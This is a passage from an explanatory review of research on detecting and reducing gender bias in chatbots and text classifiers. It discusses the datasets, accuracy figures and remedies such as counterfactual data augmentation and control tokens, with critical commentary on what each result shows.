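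Other work suggests that much of the difficulty comes from short messages. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that programs could predict the gender of English-speaking Twitter users with 80 to 85% accuracy, but that results vary greatly with the kind and amount of text.

Predicting the listener's gender has remained difficult. *Recipient Profiling* (2024) trained models to infer characteristics of a message's recipient and tested them on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Most scored between 51% and 58%, averaged over the two genders. This test was harder than the 2020 one because the datasets were unfamiliar, but the similar scores suggest that the older classifier's design wasn't the only obstacle.

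Developers who apply the 2020 classifier to a chatbot usually work with ordinary conversation. They may use its labels to make control tokens, which steer a model's replies, or to analyse conversations between two copies of a chatbot, as Smith and Williams did in *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021). For TO and AS, the results on dialogue corpora probably predict the classifier's errors in this work better than the results on rewritten utterances do.

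### Wikipedia without pronouns and names

The Wikipedia labels came from counting pronouns, so a classifier that can see the pronouns may just learn the labelling rule. The experiment that removed gendered words and names showed that pronouns are not the only signal. Its full results cover three classifiers trained only on Wikipedia. For one of them, Dinan and colleagues removed the gendered words but kept the names.

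| Text the classifier saw | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 88.65 | 88.22 | 68.58 | 81.82 |
| No explicitly gendered words | 86.94 | 74.62 | 74.33 | 78.63 |
| No explicitly gendered words or names | 82.10 | 82.52 | 55.21 | 73.28 |

Removing the gendered words lowered accuracy by only about three points on average, and removing names lowered it by another five. The researchers conclude that gender bias is deeply embedded in the language of the articles, but the classifier could also be relying on the subject's occupation or sport as well as the way the article describes them. Articles about a male footballer and a female ballet dancer would differ even if their writers treated both fairly.

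The separate columns also do not all follow the steady decline in the average. Removing names as well as gendered words raised accuracy on feminine passages by eight points but lowered it on neutral passages by nineteen. The classifier probably lost some of its ability to distinguish people from the places that many neutral pages seem to describe. The average combines that task with telling women's biographies from men's.

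### What success and failure at guessing can prove

Researchers can use a classifier to test whether texts differ, even when they don't need the labels it produces. *Detecting Gender Bias in Course Evaluations* (2024) examined whether students write differently about courses with male and female examiners. The researchers already knew the examiners' genders, but they trained classifiers to predict them from students' comments because success would show that the comments differed. They then looked at which words the classifiers relied on.

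The reasoning can be made exact for two genders. Sort all the texts into two piles by any rule that depends only on the words. Find the share of masculine texts that lands in the first pile, and subtract the share of feminine texts that lands there. Let D be the largest gap that any rule could produce. If D is 0, the two groups of texts are indistinguishable, and if D is 1, a perfect rule could separate them. A classifier is one such rule, so its average accuracy over the two genders sets a minimum for D:

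D ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 54.83% for speakers in ConvAI2 means that D is at least about 0.10, and 78.25% for listeners in the rewritten utterances means that it is at least about 0.57. These bounds are subject to sampling error, and they hold only if the labels were not derived from the text. The Yelp labels came from another classifier, so high accuracy there may show only that the two classifiers agree.

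The formula gives a minimum for the difference but no maximum. At 50% accuracy the minimum is zero, so there may be no difference, or a large one that the classifier missed. The results for TO include an example of a missed difference. The single-task classifier scored 49.39% on the rewritten utterances, about what it would score if they contained no sign of the listener's gender. The multitask classifier scored 78.25% on the same utterances, which shows that the signs were there and the single-task classifier was too weak to use them.

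Dinan and colleagues' ideal is text on which even the best classifier could only guess gender. Nobody can be sure that a classifier is the best possible, so when one scores at chance, a better one might still do better than chance on the same text. A developer could also reach 50% accuracy simply by using a poor classifier.

The classifier can succeed whether the difference it detects comes from a stereotype, a choice of topic or a mistake in the data, such as the articles about ships.

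### Scoring Wikipedia biographies

The researchers also used the multitask classifier to look for the most gendered biographies on Wikipedia. The classifier gave each paragraph a probability of being masculine on the ABOUT dimension, and the page's score was the median of those probabilities. Scores range from 0 (entirely feminine) to 1 (entirely masculine).

The average over 65,000 biographies was 0.74, with men's biographies averaging 0.90 and women's 0.042. If every biography was about either a man or a woman, about 81% were about men, so the overall average is masculine mostly because more of the biographies are about men.

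Expressed as a feminine score, the women's average is 0.958, which is higher than the men's masculine average of 0.90. The researchers suggest that biographies of women may contain more gendered text. That is possible, but the scores measure the classifier's confidence, which can depend on its training as well as on the articles. Its accuracy on Wikipedia passages was almost the same for men (87.4%) and women (86.65%).

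They then ranked the longer biographies. Five of the ten most masculine pages were about conductors, including Claudio Abbado and Zubin Mehta, and three were about actors. Five of the ten most feminine were about actresses, but three were about politicians, including Shirley Chisholm and Patsy Mink, and one about the aviator Jacqueline Cochran. A high feminine score doesn't require a stereotypically feminine career. A biography that discusses being a woman in politics might score highly for that reason alone.

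In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues looked for the most gendered paragraphs within these pages and found that many described life after retirement. The top paragraph for the actress Linda Darnell includes a sentence about her pausing her career because of her husband. The researchers see a negative stereotype about women's careers in this sentence. It may also be accurate, and either "her" or "husband" could have raised the score. Showing bias would require comparing how often Wikipedia mentions such decisions for the men and women who made them.

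### Gender labels on offensive messages

The researchers also ran the classifier on messages from an earlier dataset that were labeled safe or offensive. For each group, they calculated the percentage of gendered messages classified as masculine.

| Dimension | Safe messages (% masculine) | Offensive messages (% masculine) |
|---|---|---|
| ABOUT | 81.03 | 70.66 |
| TO | 44.68 | 60.15 |
| AS | 42.29 | 65.12 |

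By these labels, offensive messages were about women more often than safe messages were, though most messages in both groups were about men. Offensive messages were also more likely to come from men and to address men. All three differences were statistically significant.

Significance tests rule out sampling error, but they can't correct systematic errors in the classifier. Nobody knew the gender of the people who wrote these messages. If the classifier had learned from film dialogue that swearing is masculine, it would label offensive messages as masculine whoever wrote them. The AS result would then look the same as if men really did write more of them. The ABOUT result is somewhat more reliable, because names and pronouns often reveal who a message is about.

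The researchers also found the 20 most frequent words for each gender in messages that the classifier had labelled on ABOUT with a probability above 70%, leaving out very short and very common words. Of the 20 words for women, 15 were explicitly gendered, sexual or swear words, compared with 5 of the 20 for men. Since "woman" and a sexual insult would both count, these totals don't show how much of the gap comes from hostility and how much from ordinary words for women.

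## Later datasets and models that judge whether dialogue is biased

The 2020 classifier could label a reply about women as feminine, but it couldn't tell whether the reply insulted women or defended them. Researchers later asked people to judge directly whether dialogue was prejudiced, and trained models on their answers.

### Four questions about each reply

Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, introduced CDial-Bias, a set of 28,343 question-reply pairs from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They collected the pairs by searching for keywords about race (10,871 pairs), gender (8,384), region (5,031) and occupation (4,057). The gender keywords included "housewife", "virtuous" and "discrimination against men".

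At least three crowdworkers labelled each reply in four steps:

1. They decided whether they needed the question to judge the reply, and saw it only if they did.
2. They decided whether the reply expressed a bias, discussed bias as a phenomenon or was irrelevant. Labelling stopped there for irrelevant replies.
3. They named the group concerned in their own words.
4. They labelled the attitude towards that group as anti-bias, neutral or biased.

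A reply can be biased without containing an insult. When asked whether female students get better grades than male students, one person replied that university researchers are all men and university teachers are all women. The dataset labels this reply as biased. Of the dataset's gender replies, 1,780 were biased, 2,631 neutral, 3,895 irrelevant and only 78 anti-bias.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for attitude, compared with 0.51 for offensiveness in Sap and colleagues' data. It was lower for the other labels, at 0.46 for whether the reply needed its question and 0.54 for whether bias was expressed or discussed.

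In CDial-Bias, a reply counted as biased if even one worker said so, while the most common answer decided the other labels. If three workers each independently have a 20% chance of calling a borderline reply biased, the reply has a 49% chance of getting the label, compared with 10% under a majority vote. The share of biased replies in CDial-Bias is therefore not comparable with shares in datasets that use majority votes.

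### What the question adds to the reply

In one pair, someone asks whether the Bai people of Dali are very grumpy, and the reply is that one shouldn't make hasty generalisations. Without the question, the reply names no group and gives little sign of opposing a stereotype.

Zhou and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on the data and scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are biased) and recall (the share of biased texts that the classifier flags).

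F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their best classifier had an average F1 of 63.9 out of 100 over the four labels (irrelevant, anti-bias, neutral and biased), weighted by how common each label was. On biased replies alone it scored 59.9, compared with 27.0 for random guessing and 13.9 for Baidu's commercial toxicity filter. The best classifier was also trained to predict the topic and the answers to the first two steps, but this raised the average by only 0.8 points over a plain classifier, less than the typical variation between training settings.

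To test the value of context, they trained the plain classifier with and without the questions.

| Text the classifier saw | Replies clear on their own | Replies that need the question | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 67.79 | 55.58 | 63.07 |
| Reply only | 70.43 | 53.34 | 63.00 |

Including the question raised the classifier's score by about two points on replies where people had needed it and lowered the score by almost three on replies where they hadn't. The classifier made little use of the question. Even with it included, the classifier scored twelve points lower on replies that depended on the question than on the others.

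The researchers then applied their best classifier to four Chinese language models, which each answered 262 questions ten times. A manual check of 100 replies per model gave a ranking similar to the classifier's. EVA2.0, which seldom gave trivial answers, produced biased replies most often. CDial-GPT did so less often, but it answered "I don't know" to 13 of the 100 questions in the manual check. A low rate of detected bias can therefore mean that a model avoids the subject.

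### Biased sentences paired with rewrites

CORGI-PM is a Chinese dataset of single sentences, mostly from existing text collections, and not of dialogue. To build it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CORGI-PM*, used word vectors to find words that lay closer to "she" or to "he", and then selected sentences that contained them. Six trained annotators, three women and three men, marked each sentence as biased or not and sorted the biased ones into three categories:

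- stereotyped activities and career choices
- stereotyped descriptions and inferences
- openly expressed stereotyped attitudes, norms and beliefs

One sentence can belong to several categories. The advertised total of 32,900 sentences seems to include such sentences more than once, since the 5,200 biased and 22,500 unbiased ones add up to only 27,700.

The annotators also rewrote every biased sentence while trying to keep its meaning. They replaced gendered pronouns with neutral ones and gendered adjectives with neutral descriptions, or added a comment where neither change was enough.

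*Overview of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement among CORGI-PM's annotators was 0.935 on whether a sentence was biased and 0.802 on its category. But the project encouraged annotators to leave out sentences they were unsure about, and dropped sentences that received contradictory labels in a cross-check. CORGI-PM therefore contains fewer borderline cases than a detector would meet in ordinary text.

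### The 2025 competition

Li and colleagues used CORGI-PM for a shared task at NLPCC, a conference on Chinese language processing. Teams in a shared task compete by building systems for the same data, and this one had three subtasks.

| Subtask | Measure | Organisers' baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a sentence is biased | F1 | 0.653 | 0.850 |
| Classify the kind of bias | F1 | 0.526 | 0.646 |
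| Mitigate the bias by rewriting the sentence | average of BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L | 0.091 | 0.294 |

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L all measure how closely the wording of a rewrite matches a human one.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists the precision and recall of four leading teams. The figures fit a test set of 100 biased and 100 unbiased sentences. If that was the test set, the winner flagged 91 of the biased sentences and 23 of the unbiased ones. A team called Prompt flagged all 100 biased sentences but also 81 of the unbiased ones, and still had an F1 of 0.712. A program that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.667, slightly more than the organisers' baseline.

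### Staged reasoning and preference optimisation

A team from Zhengzhou University came first in all three subtasks. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba language model with about 7 billion parameters.

For detection, they had the model reason in written steps. It first identified a group in the sentence and the attribute the sentence gave it, such as women and a lower average income. It then judged whether linking the two was biased. Finally, it checked whether the sentence agreed with the link or opposed it, so that a sentence quoting a stereotype to reject it would not count as biased.

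The middle stage can go wrong when a claim is factual. The team gives "women earn less" as an example of a biased statement, although it could be reporting an accurate average.

On the validation data, which the team used during development, fine-tuning alone gave a detection F1 of 0.72, and staged reasoning raised it to 0.87. GPT-4o scored 0.82 without special training. For classification, the model assessed each category separately, gave a reason and then combined its answers, which raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.68.

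Cheng and colleagues also examined 50 classification errors. Since 38% involved stereotyped descriptions, they suggest that this category is the hardest to classify. But stereotyped descriptions make up the same share of the category labels in CORGI-PM's validation data, so their share of the errors may only reflect how common they are.

For rewriting, the team used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer was the human rewrite. GPT-4 wrote the worse one, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning or did both. The penalty for each pair is:

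−ln σ(β × [ln(P(better) / P₀(better)) − ln(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives the same answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start P and P₀ are equal, so the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the penalty falls to 0.22. This method raised the validation score for rewriting from 0.248 to 0.286.

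### Low-rank tuning and voting

Wu and colleagues, who came fourth overall, started from the same Qwen model. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = W + B × A

W is a large table of numbers, while B and A are narrow ones. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers.

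Unbiased sentences outnumbered biased ones by about five to one in the training data. For classification, the team split the unbiased sentences into five parts and combined each part with all the biased ones. They tuned one model on each of these balanced sets and a sixth on all the data. The system accepted an answer if at least four of the six models agreed on it, and otherwise used the models' confidence scores.

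Even with voting, the classification score was 0.453, below the organisers' baseline. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to reusing the detection settings and ignoring the imbalance between the three kinds of bias.

Their detector flagged about 99 of the 100 biased test sentences but also about 76 of the unbiased ones. They report tuning it on 4,172 biased sentences. If the tuning data included no unbiased sentences, that would explain the false alarms.

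For rewriting, they added the predicted kind of bias to the prompt and tried three temperatures, which made almost no difference. Their official score was 0.265.

### Rewriting a sentence does not change its source

"Mitigation" in this competition means correcting a given sentence. A system might receive "Girls should choose easy subjects" and return "Students should choose subjects that suit them". If a chatbot wrote the original, even an excellent rewrite leaves that chatbot just as likely to write the same sentence for the next user. Cheng and colleagues trained a better rewriter but did not change any model that had produced biased text.

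A developer could place such a rewriter between a chatbot and its users. That would be mitigation in the wider sense if it made the replies users received less biased, but the competition didn't test whether it would.

Comparing a model's rewrites with human ones doesn't directly measure how biased the model's rewrites are. A model that changes very little can score well because most of the original sentence is still there. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that Davinci, a large version of GPT-3, mostly changed pronouns and adjectives. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human rewrites, was 0.776, against 0.359 for the much smaller Babbage, which they had fine-tuned on CORGI-PM. Human raters nevertheless found Babbage's rewrites more coherent and less biased. They rated bias at 0.69 for Babbage and 0.96 for Davinci, but Li and colleagues describe a scale that starts at 1, so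 the exact numbers are doubtful.

### How closely language models agree with people

Developers can now ask a general language model whether a text is biased instead of training a classifier. To measure how far its answers agree with people's beyond chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) had language models label search passages as neutral or biased towards men or women. On their own set of 893 passages, GPT-4o matched the human labels 80% of the time. Most passages were neutral, so chance agreement was about 64%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46. On an older dataset about gender stereotypes, kappa was 0.86.

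Adding one labelled example to the prompt raised kappa for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.22 to 0.57 on the 893 passages. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 0.33, below the 0.39 of a simple word count, although the word count only had to separate neutral passages from the rest.

Some of this agreement is about gender, not prejudice. Mousavian and colleagues count a passage about a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother" as biased towards men, although it only describes a boy. Their prompt also tells the model to consider how often words such as "he" and "she" appear. The resulting label is close to masculine on the ABOUT dimension of the 2020 scheme.

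Automatic detectors can also disagree with each other. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), a language model confirmed only 61% of the gender-bias flags that another automatic system had raised in translations. Spelling and punctuation can also affect a verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 answers to questions that invite stereotypes about age, religion, gender and other traits. Models then judged which of two people each answer pointed to, if either. At realistic levels of noise, Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on 4% to 12% of the answers and GPT-5.4 on about 2%. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. Chatbot users often type informally, so a weak judge could overstate the bias in their messages.

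### When people disagree about bias

When people disagree about whether a comment is sexist, a detector can't match all of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for *What Majority Labels Hide*. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and the dataset keeps all three answers. Models made more errors on comments the annotators disagreed about.

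Two kinds of model had fairly similar overall scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much as sexist, including religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Smaller models trained on the comments missed sexism that was implicit, told women how to behave or sounded kind.

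Older evidence on implicit hostility was more encouraging. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study by Jaremko and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 recognised implicitly abusive language nearly as well as people did. However, abuse is a narrower category than sexism, and people may agree more easily on what counts as abuse.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried training a model on the annotators' disagreement. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, the model's target was two thirds instead of a plain yes. Its answers matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and it still couldn't reliably identify which comments were contested.

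People who label text for sexism may disagree mostly about what counts as neutral. For *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025), experts in gender studies labelled tweets about British politics as sexist, anti-sexist or neutral. They sometimes disagreed, but no tweet received both a sexist and an anti-sexist label.

Differences between languages and dialects are harder to interpret. Models did worse on Egyptian Arabic than on the other two dialects, and neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect fully explained the gap. Each group of annotators judged only its own dialect, so the data can't show whether Egyptians and Saudis would disagree about the same comment. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested six models' own stereotypes in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese and found that translation changed which traits the models linked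 to gender. A detector that works well in English therefore needs to be tested separately in each other language.

### Bias across several turns

Each conversation in CDial-Bias has only one question and one reply, so it can't include a stereotype that builds up over several turns. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the user's side of 10,195 five-turn conversations, including 3,098 about gender. In some, the user names a group early on and later refers to it only as "they". In others, the user first has the model paraphrase a biased claim and then asks a related question.

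GPT-4 judged each final reply. For stereotypes, it found ChatGPT biased in 2% of the conversations that spread a stereotype over several questions and in 37% of those that planted a biased claim. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the biased statement behind each conversation, an advantage that a detector in ordinary use would lack.

Detection is much harder without that help. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (Arronte Alvarez and Xie Fincham, 2026) tested models on 1,727 conversations between a language student and an AI tutor. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated these from real conversations and inserted into each one a turn that was stereotyped, went against a stereotype or was neutral. The stereotypes covered more than gender. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right label 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 33% for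 guessing.

Claude recognised 90% of the neutral conversations, 56% of the stereotyped ones and 18% of those that went against a stereotype. The 18% may partly reflect how the conversations were labelled, since a remark about a strong woman can look neutral to someone who isn't thinking of the stereotype. But all three models reported average confidence of about 90% or more when they were wrong, and they changed only 0.1% of their answers when asked to reconsider.

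Some differences appear only when conversations are compared. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) selected cases in which voice models had given every speaker the same negative decision, then challenged that decision over four more turns and recorded how readily each model changed it. This readiness varied with the speaker's apparent age and gender, and the gender differences were larger in GLM-4-Voice than in Qwen2.5.

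## Steering replies with gender labels and rebalanced data

Developers can use gender labels to steer a model's replies as well as to describe them. They can attach labels to training conversations so that the model learns which replies go with each label, and an operator can later request one kind. They can also rebalance the conversations so that women and men appear more evenly. Dinan and colleagues tried both approaches in 2019, the year before they proposed the three-way scheme.

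### How a model amplified the bias in LIGHT

They worked with the fantasy conversations in LIGHT because these were the most lopsided of the six dialogue collections they examined.

| Collection | Masculine share of gendered words (%) |
|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73.4 |
| Reddit | 69.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 65.9 |
| Daily Dialog | 59.04 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53.45 |
| ConvAI2 | 50.05 |

Part of the imbalance comes from the characters themselves. LIGHT has 258 male characters and 159 female ones, while the numbers in ConvAI2 are nearly equal. The personas also influenced what crowdworkers wrote. One persona describes a wife who spends her days cooking and cleaning, and the worker who played her talked to a merchant about little except cleaning the room.

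The researchers took a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, fine-tuned it on LIGHT and had it reply to conversations from the test set. They then sorted these conversations by the gendered words in the human-written reply.

| Gendered words in the human reply | Share of test set (%) | Gendered words, human (% of all words) | Gendered words, model (% of all words) | Masculine share, human (%) | Masculine share, model (%) |
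|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 0 | 2.37 | – | 88.39 |
| Only masculine | 27.21 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 100 | 90.26 |
| Only feminine | 7.61 | 4.03 | 2.44 | 0 | 77.99 |
| Both | 4.63 | 6.67 | 3.05 | 50.71 | 80.05 |

When the person used only feminine words, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were masculine. For example, after an angel gave her name as Abigail, the model replied, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

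The 78% figure doesn't measure amplification by itself. The model hadn't seen the human reply, so it couldn't know that the person had used only feminine words. A fairer comparison combines all four rows:

overall masculine share = sum of (share of test set × rate of gendered words × masculine share) / sum of (share of test set × rate of gendered words)

If replies in the four rows are about equally long, the result is about 74% for people and 88% for the model. Gendered words also made up roughly 2.8% of the model's words, compared with 1.7% of people's. By this estimate, the model amplified the imbalance in its training data.

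Dinan and colleagues connect this with the tendency of generative models to produce generic text. Their use of beam search may also have contributed. Beam search keeps the most probable partial replies at each step (five, in this case) and returns the most probable complete one. If two replies are identical except that one has "king" (60% probability) and the other has "queen" (40%), beam search always returns the one with "king".

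Balanced training data might not have been enough to balance the replies. By the same calculation, about 71% of the gendered words were masculine on the LIGHT test set when the model was fine-tuned on ConvAI2, where masculine and feminine words are equally common. This may be because the model was first trained on Reddit and because the LIGHT conversations include many men.

### Swapping the gendered words

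The simplest of the three remedies was counterfactual data augmentation. A program copied every conversation that contained a gendered word and replaced each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart from a list, so "the king raised a glass" became "the queen raised a glass". The model then trained on both the originals and the copies.

Suppose the original text has 734 masculine and 266 feminine words, all on the list. The copy has 266 masculine and 734 feminine words, so the combined text has 1,000 of each. The copies also balance how often other words appear with masculine and feminine ones. If "cleaning" occurs in 90 conversations that mention a wife and 10 that mention a husband, it occurs in 100 of each in the combined text.

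The method changes only words that have a listed counterpart. Automatic swaps can also produce bad grammar. "Her" should become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her sword", and a program that doesn't check the rest of the sentence will get one of them wrong.

### Writing new characters and conversations

To avoid such errors, the researchers also paid annotators to rewrite each gendered persona for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen, for example. The annotators also swapped the genders of other people in the description, so a daughter described through her father became a son described through his mother.

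Swapping alone would have carried over any sexist descriptions, so crowdworkers also invented new characters. The researchers asked them for strong, diverse descriptions without stereotypes and showed them examples, such as a woman who is passionate about exploring the world. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. Dinan and colleagues report that they discarded the new male personas to bring the totals close to balance, but their table still lists 120 men among the new characters. They also report adding 2,629 personas, but the rows of the same table add up to 2,979.

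Other workers then used the balanced personas to write 507 new conversations, with instructions to assume that women and men were equals in the fantasy world. The conversations contained 6,658 utterances, about 6% of the original dataset's size.

### Telling the model which words to use

The remaining remedy, control tokens, leaves the conversations as they are and adds a label to each one:

1. A program checks each human reply against lists of gendered words and puts it into one of four bins: no gendered words, only masculine, only feminine, or both.
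2. It adds a token for that bin to the context.
3. The model learns to predict the reply from the context and the token together.
4. When the chatbot is in use, there is no human reply to check, so the operator chooses the token.

The model therefore learns P(reply | context, token) instead of P(reply | context). If replies with the "only feminine" token often contain "queen" and never contain "king", the token raises the probability of "queen" and lowers that of "king".

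The lists included adjectives as well as nouns, so the bins may also depend on words that aren't gendered by meaning. For example, the human reply to the angel, which began "Abigail! Such a beautiful name", was in the "only feminine" bin, probably because one of the lists counts "beautiful" as feminine.

### What each remedy changed

The researchers trained a separate model with each of the three remedies and another with all three combined. The last column shows the same estimate as before, calculated over the whole test set.

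| Model | Gendered words where the person used none (% of all words) | Masculine share where the person used only feminine words (%) | Masculine share overall (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| No remedy | 2.37 | 77.99 | 88 |
| Swapped copies | 0.88 | 56.18 | 68 |
| New conversations | 2.76 | 72.10 | 83 |
| Control tokens | 0.14 | 2.69 | 77 |
| All three | 0.14 | 7.13 | 75 |

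The control tokens seem to work far better than the other remedies, but the comparison favours them because the researchers gave the model the token that matched the human reply in each test conversation. The drop from 78% to 7% in the combined model shows that it followed the token. Its overall masculine share was also close to the human one because the tokens came from the human replies. The amplification was nearly gone, but the imbalance in LIGHT remained.

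The model trained on swapped copies had no such hint, but it reduced the masculine share to about 68% and used far fewer gendered words. Its training data should have been close to balanced, so the remaining imbalance probably came from the unswapped test conversations and the earlier training on Reddit. The new conversations alone had little effect, which is unsurprising for such a small addition.

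Word overlap with the human replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.99 for the combined model and 11.42 for the model without a remedy. Both scores are low because a conversation can continue in many ways.

A safety classifier labeled 14.25% of the original model's replies offensive, compared with 13.0% of the human replies and 10.37% of the combined model's. The combined model's lower rate is an improvement, but only indirect evidence about gender bias, because the classifier labels a polite stereotype safe.

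People also compared conversations from the original model with conversations from the combined model, whose token was fixed at "no gendered words". They found the two models about equally engaging, but had more difficulty guessing the speaker's gender from the combined model's side. The researchers asked about the speaker's gender because doing so worked better than asking directly about sexism or bias. The answers therefore show that the text was less gendered, but don't establish whether it was less prejudiced.

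### When the token is always "no gendered words"

Holding this token fixed lowers the combined model's word-overlap score only slightly, from 11.99 with matching tokens to 11.61. The drop is larger where people had used both masculine and feminine words, from 12.22 to 10.72.

Word overlap misses much of what the chatbot can no longer talk about. People used at least one gendered word in 39% of the test replies. With the token fixed, such words made up only about 0.2% of the words in the model's output, even in conversations that called for them. "King" and "queen" were both among the model's 20 most frequent words with matching tokens, but neither was with the fixed one. Fixing the token therefore reduces the number of kings without adding any women to the game. If a visitor asks a princess who rules the castle, this setting discourages a good answer such as "my mother, the queen".

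A reply that avoids gender is sometimes better. In one test conversation, a ghost with no memory of its past life was asked whether it had been a man or a woman. The original model replied, "i am not a man. i am a man of the forest." The combined model answered that it didn't remember.

The setting also lets through any bias expressed without gendered words, such as the LIGHT girl's line about cleaning and cooking. The lists lack "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT, so a reply that insults a woman with either word can count as free of gendered words.

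### Steering by ABOUT, TO and AS

Dinan and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a classifier could choose the tokens instead of a word list. After building the three-way classifier, they used it to label 250,000 utterances from Reddit, which was not among its training corpora. They put the labels in front of the utterances as tokens and trained three generators, one for each dimension. For comparison, they trained a fourth generator using tokens based on a word list. For this generator, an utterance with more feminine than masculine words got the feminine token, and one with equal numbers, or none, got the neutral token.

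Each generator then produced 1,000 replies to ConvAI2 utterances with the feminine token and 1,000 with the masculine one. The researchers counted the gendered words in the replies and reported the percentage that were masculine. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| Token | Gendered words | Masculine (%) | Masculine words | Feminine words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT:feminine | 1,151 | 19.72 | 227 | 924 |
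| TO:feminine | 246 | 48.0 | 118 | 128 |
| AS:feminine | 227 | 51.0 | 116 | 111 |
| Word list, feminine | 1,158 | 18.22 | 211 | 947 |
| ABOUT:masculine | 800 | 91.62 | 733 | 67 |
| TO:masculine | 372 | 75.0 | 279 | 93 |
| AS:masculine | 402 | 71.6 | 288 | 114 |
| Word list, masculine | 1,459 | 94.8 | 1,383 | 76 |

The ABOUT tokens have a strong effect, as expected, because people who talk about a woman often write "she" or "her". The simple word list does slightly better, but it has an advantage in this test because the researchers also counted gendered words from a list.

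The two AS tokens produce nearly the same number of feminine words (111 and 114) and differ almost entirely in masculine words. Dinan and colleagues trace the even split for AS:feminine and TO:feminine to the classifier's training data. Fewer than half of the gendered words in female speakers' lines are feminine in ConvAI2, and only a third are in OpenSubtitles. They compare this with the Bechdel test, a check of whether a work of fiction has two women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

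Counting gendered words is a poor test of AS and TO, because a person can sound like a man or a woman without using any. The sample replies show the effect of AS better. With AS:feminine, one reply began "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", and with AS:masculine, another began "You can do it bro!" The tokens clearly change the style, but towards a rather stereotyped idea of how women and men talk. ABOUT:feminine produced a worse reply when someone suggested making friends in a club or at work, which was that the problem is "she's a girl", so there are few opportunities.

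These results show that a developer can push a model towards one gender or the other, but they don't measure a reduction in bias. The table has no row for an unsteered model, so a reader can't tell whether AS:feminine lowered the number of masculine words or AS:masculine raised it. It also has no row for the neutral token, which would be the natural choice for someone who wanted less gendered replies.

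The researchers also didn't test their idea of a chatbot that keeps its persona but treats everyone alike, which would have required changing only the user's gender and comparing the replies. The classifier's frequent errors on TO and AS in ordinary dialogue are another obstacle, because the generator learns from them. Smith and Williams later set tokens from the classifier's labels to "neutral" and measured the effect in conversations between two copies of a chatbot.

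### Gender bins in BlenderBot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) again used word lists and included an unsteered model for comparison. They applied the four bins to BlenderBot, a Facebook AI chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with the tokens and had it reply to 2,000 contexts from ConvAI2 and 2,000 from Reddit. The first four columns appear to give the percentage of replies with at least one masculine or feminine word, and the last gives the percentage of replies to Reddit contexts that a safety classifier flagged.

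| Setting | ConvAI2, masculine | ConvAI2, feminine | Reddit, masculine | Reddit, feminine | Reddit, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 4.3 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| No gendered words | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Only feminine | 2.15 | 68.4 | 2.7 | 39.7 | 9.8 |
| Only masculine | 65.5 | 2.9 | 36.8 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Both | 49.4 | 57.1 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 9.6 |

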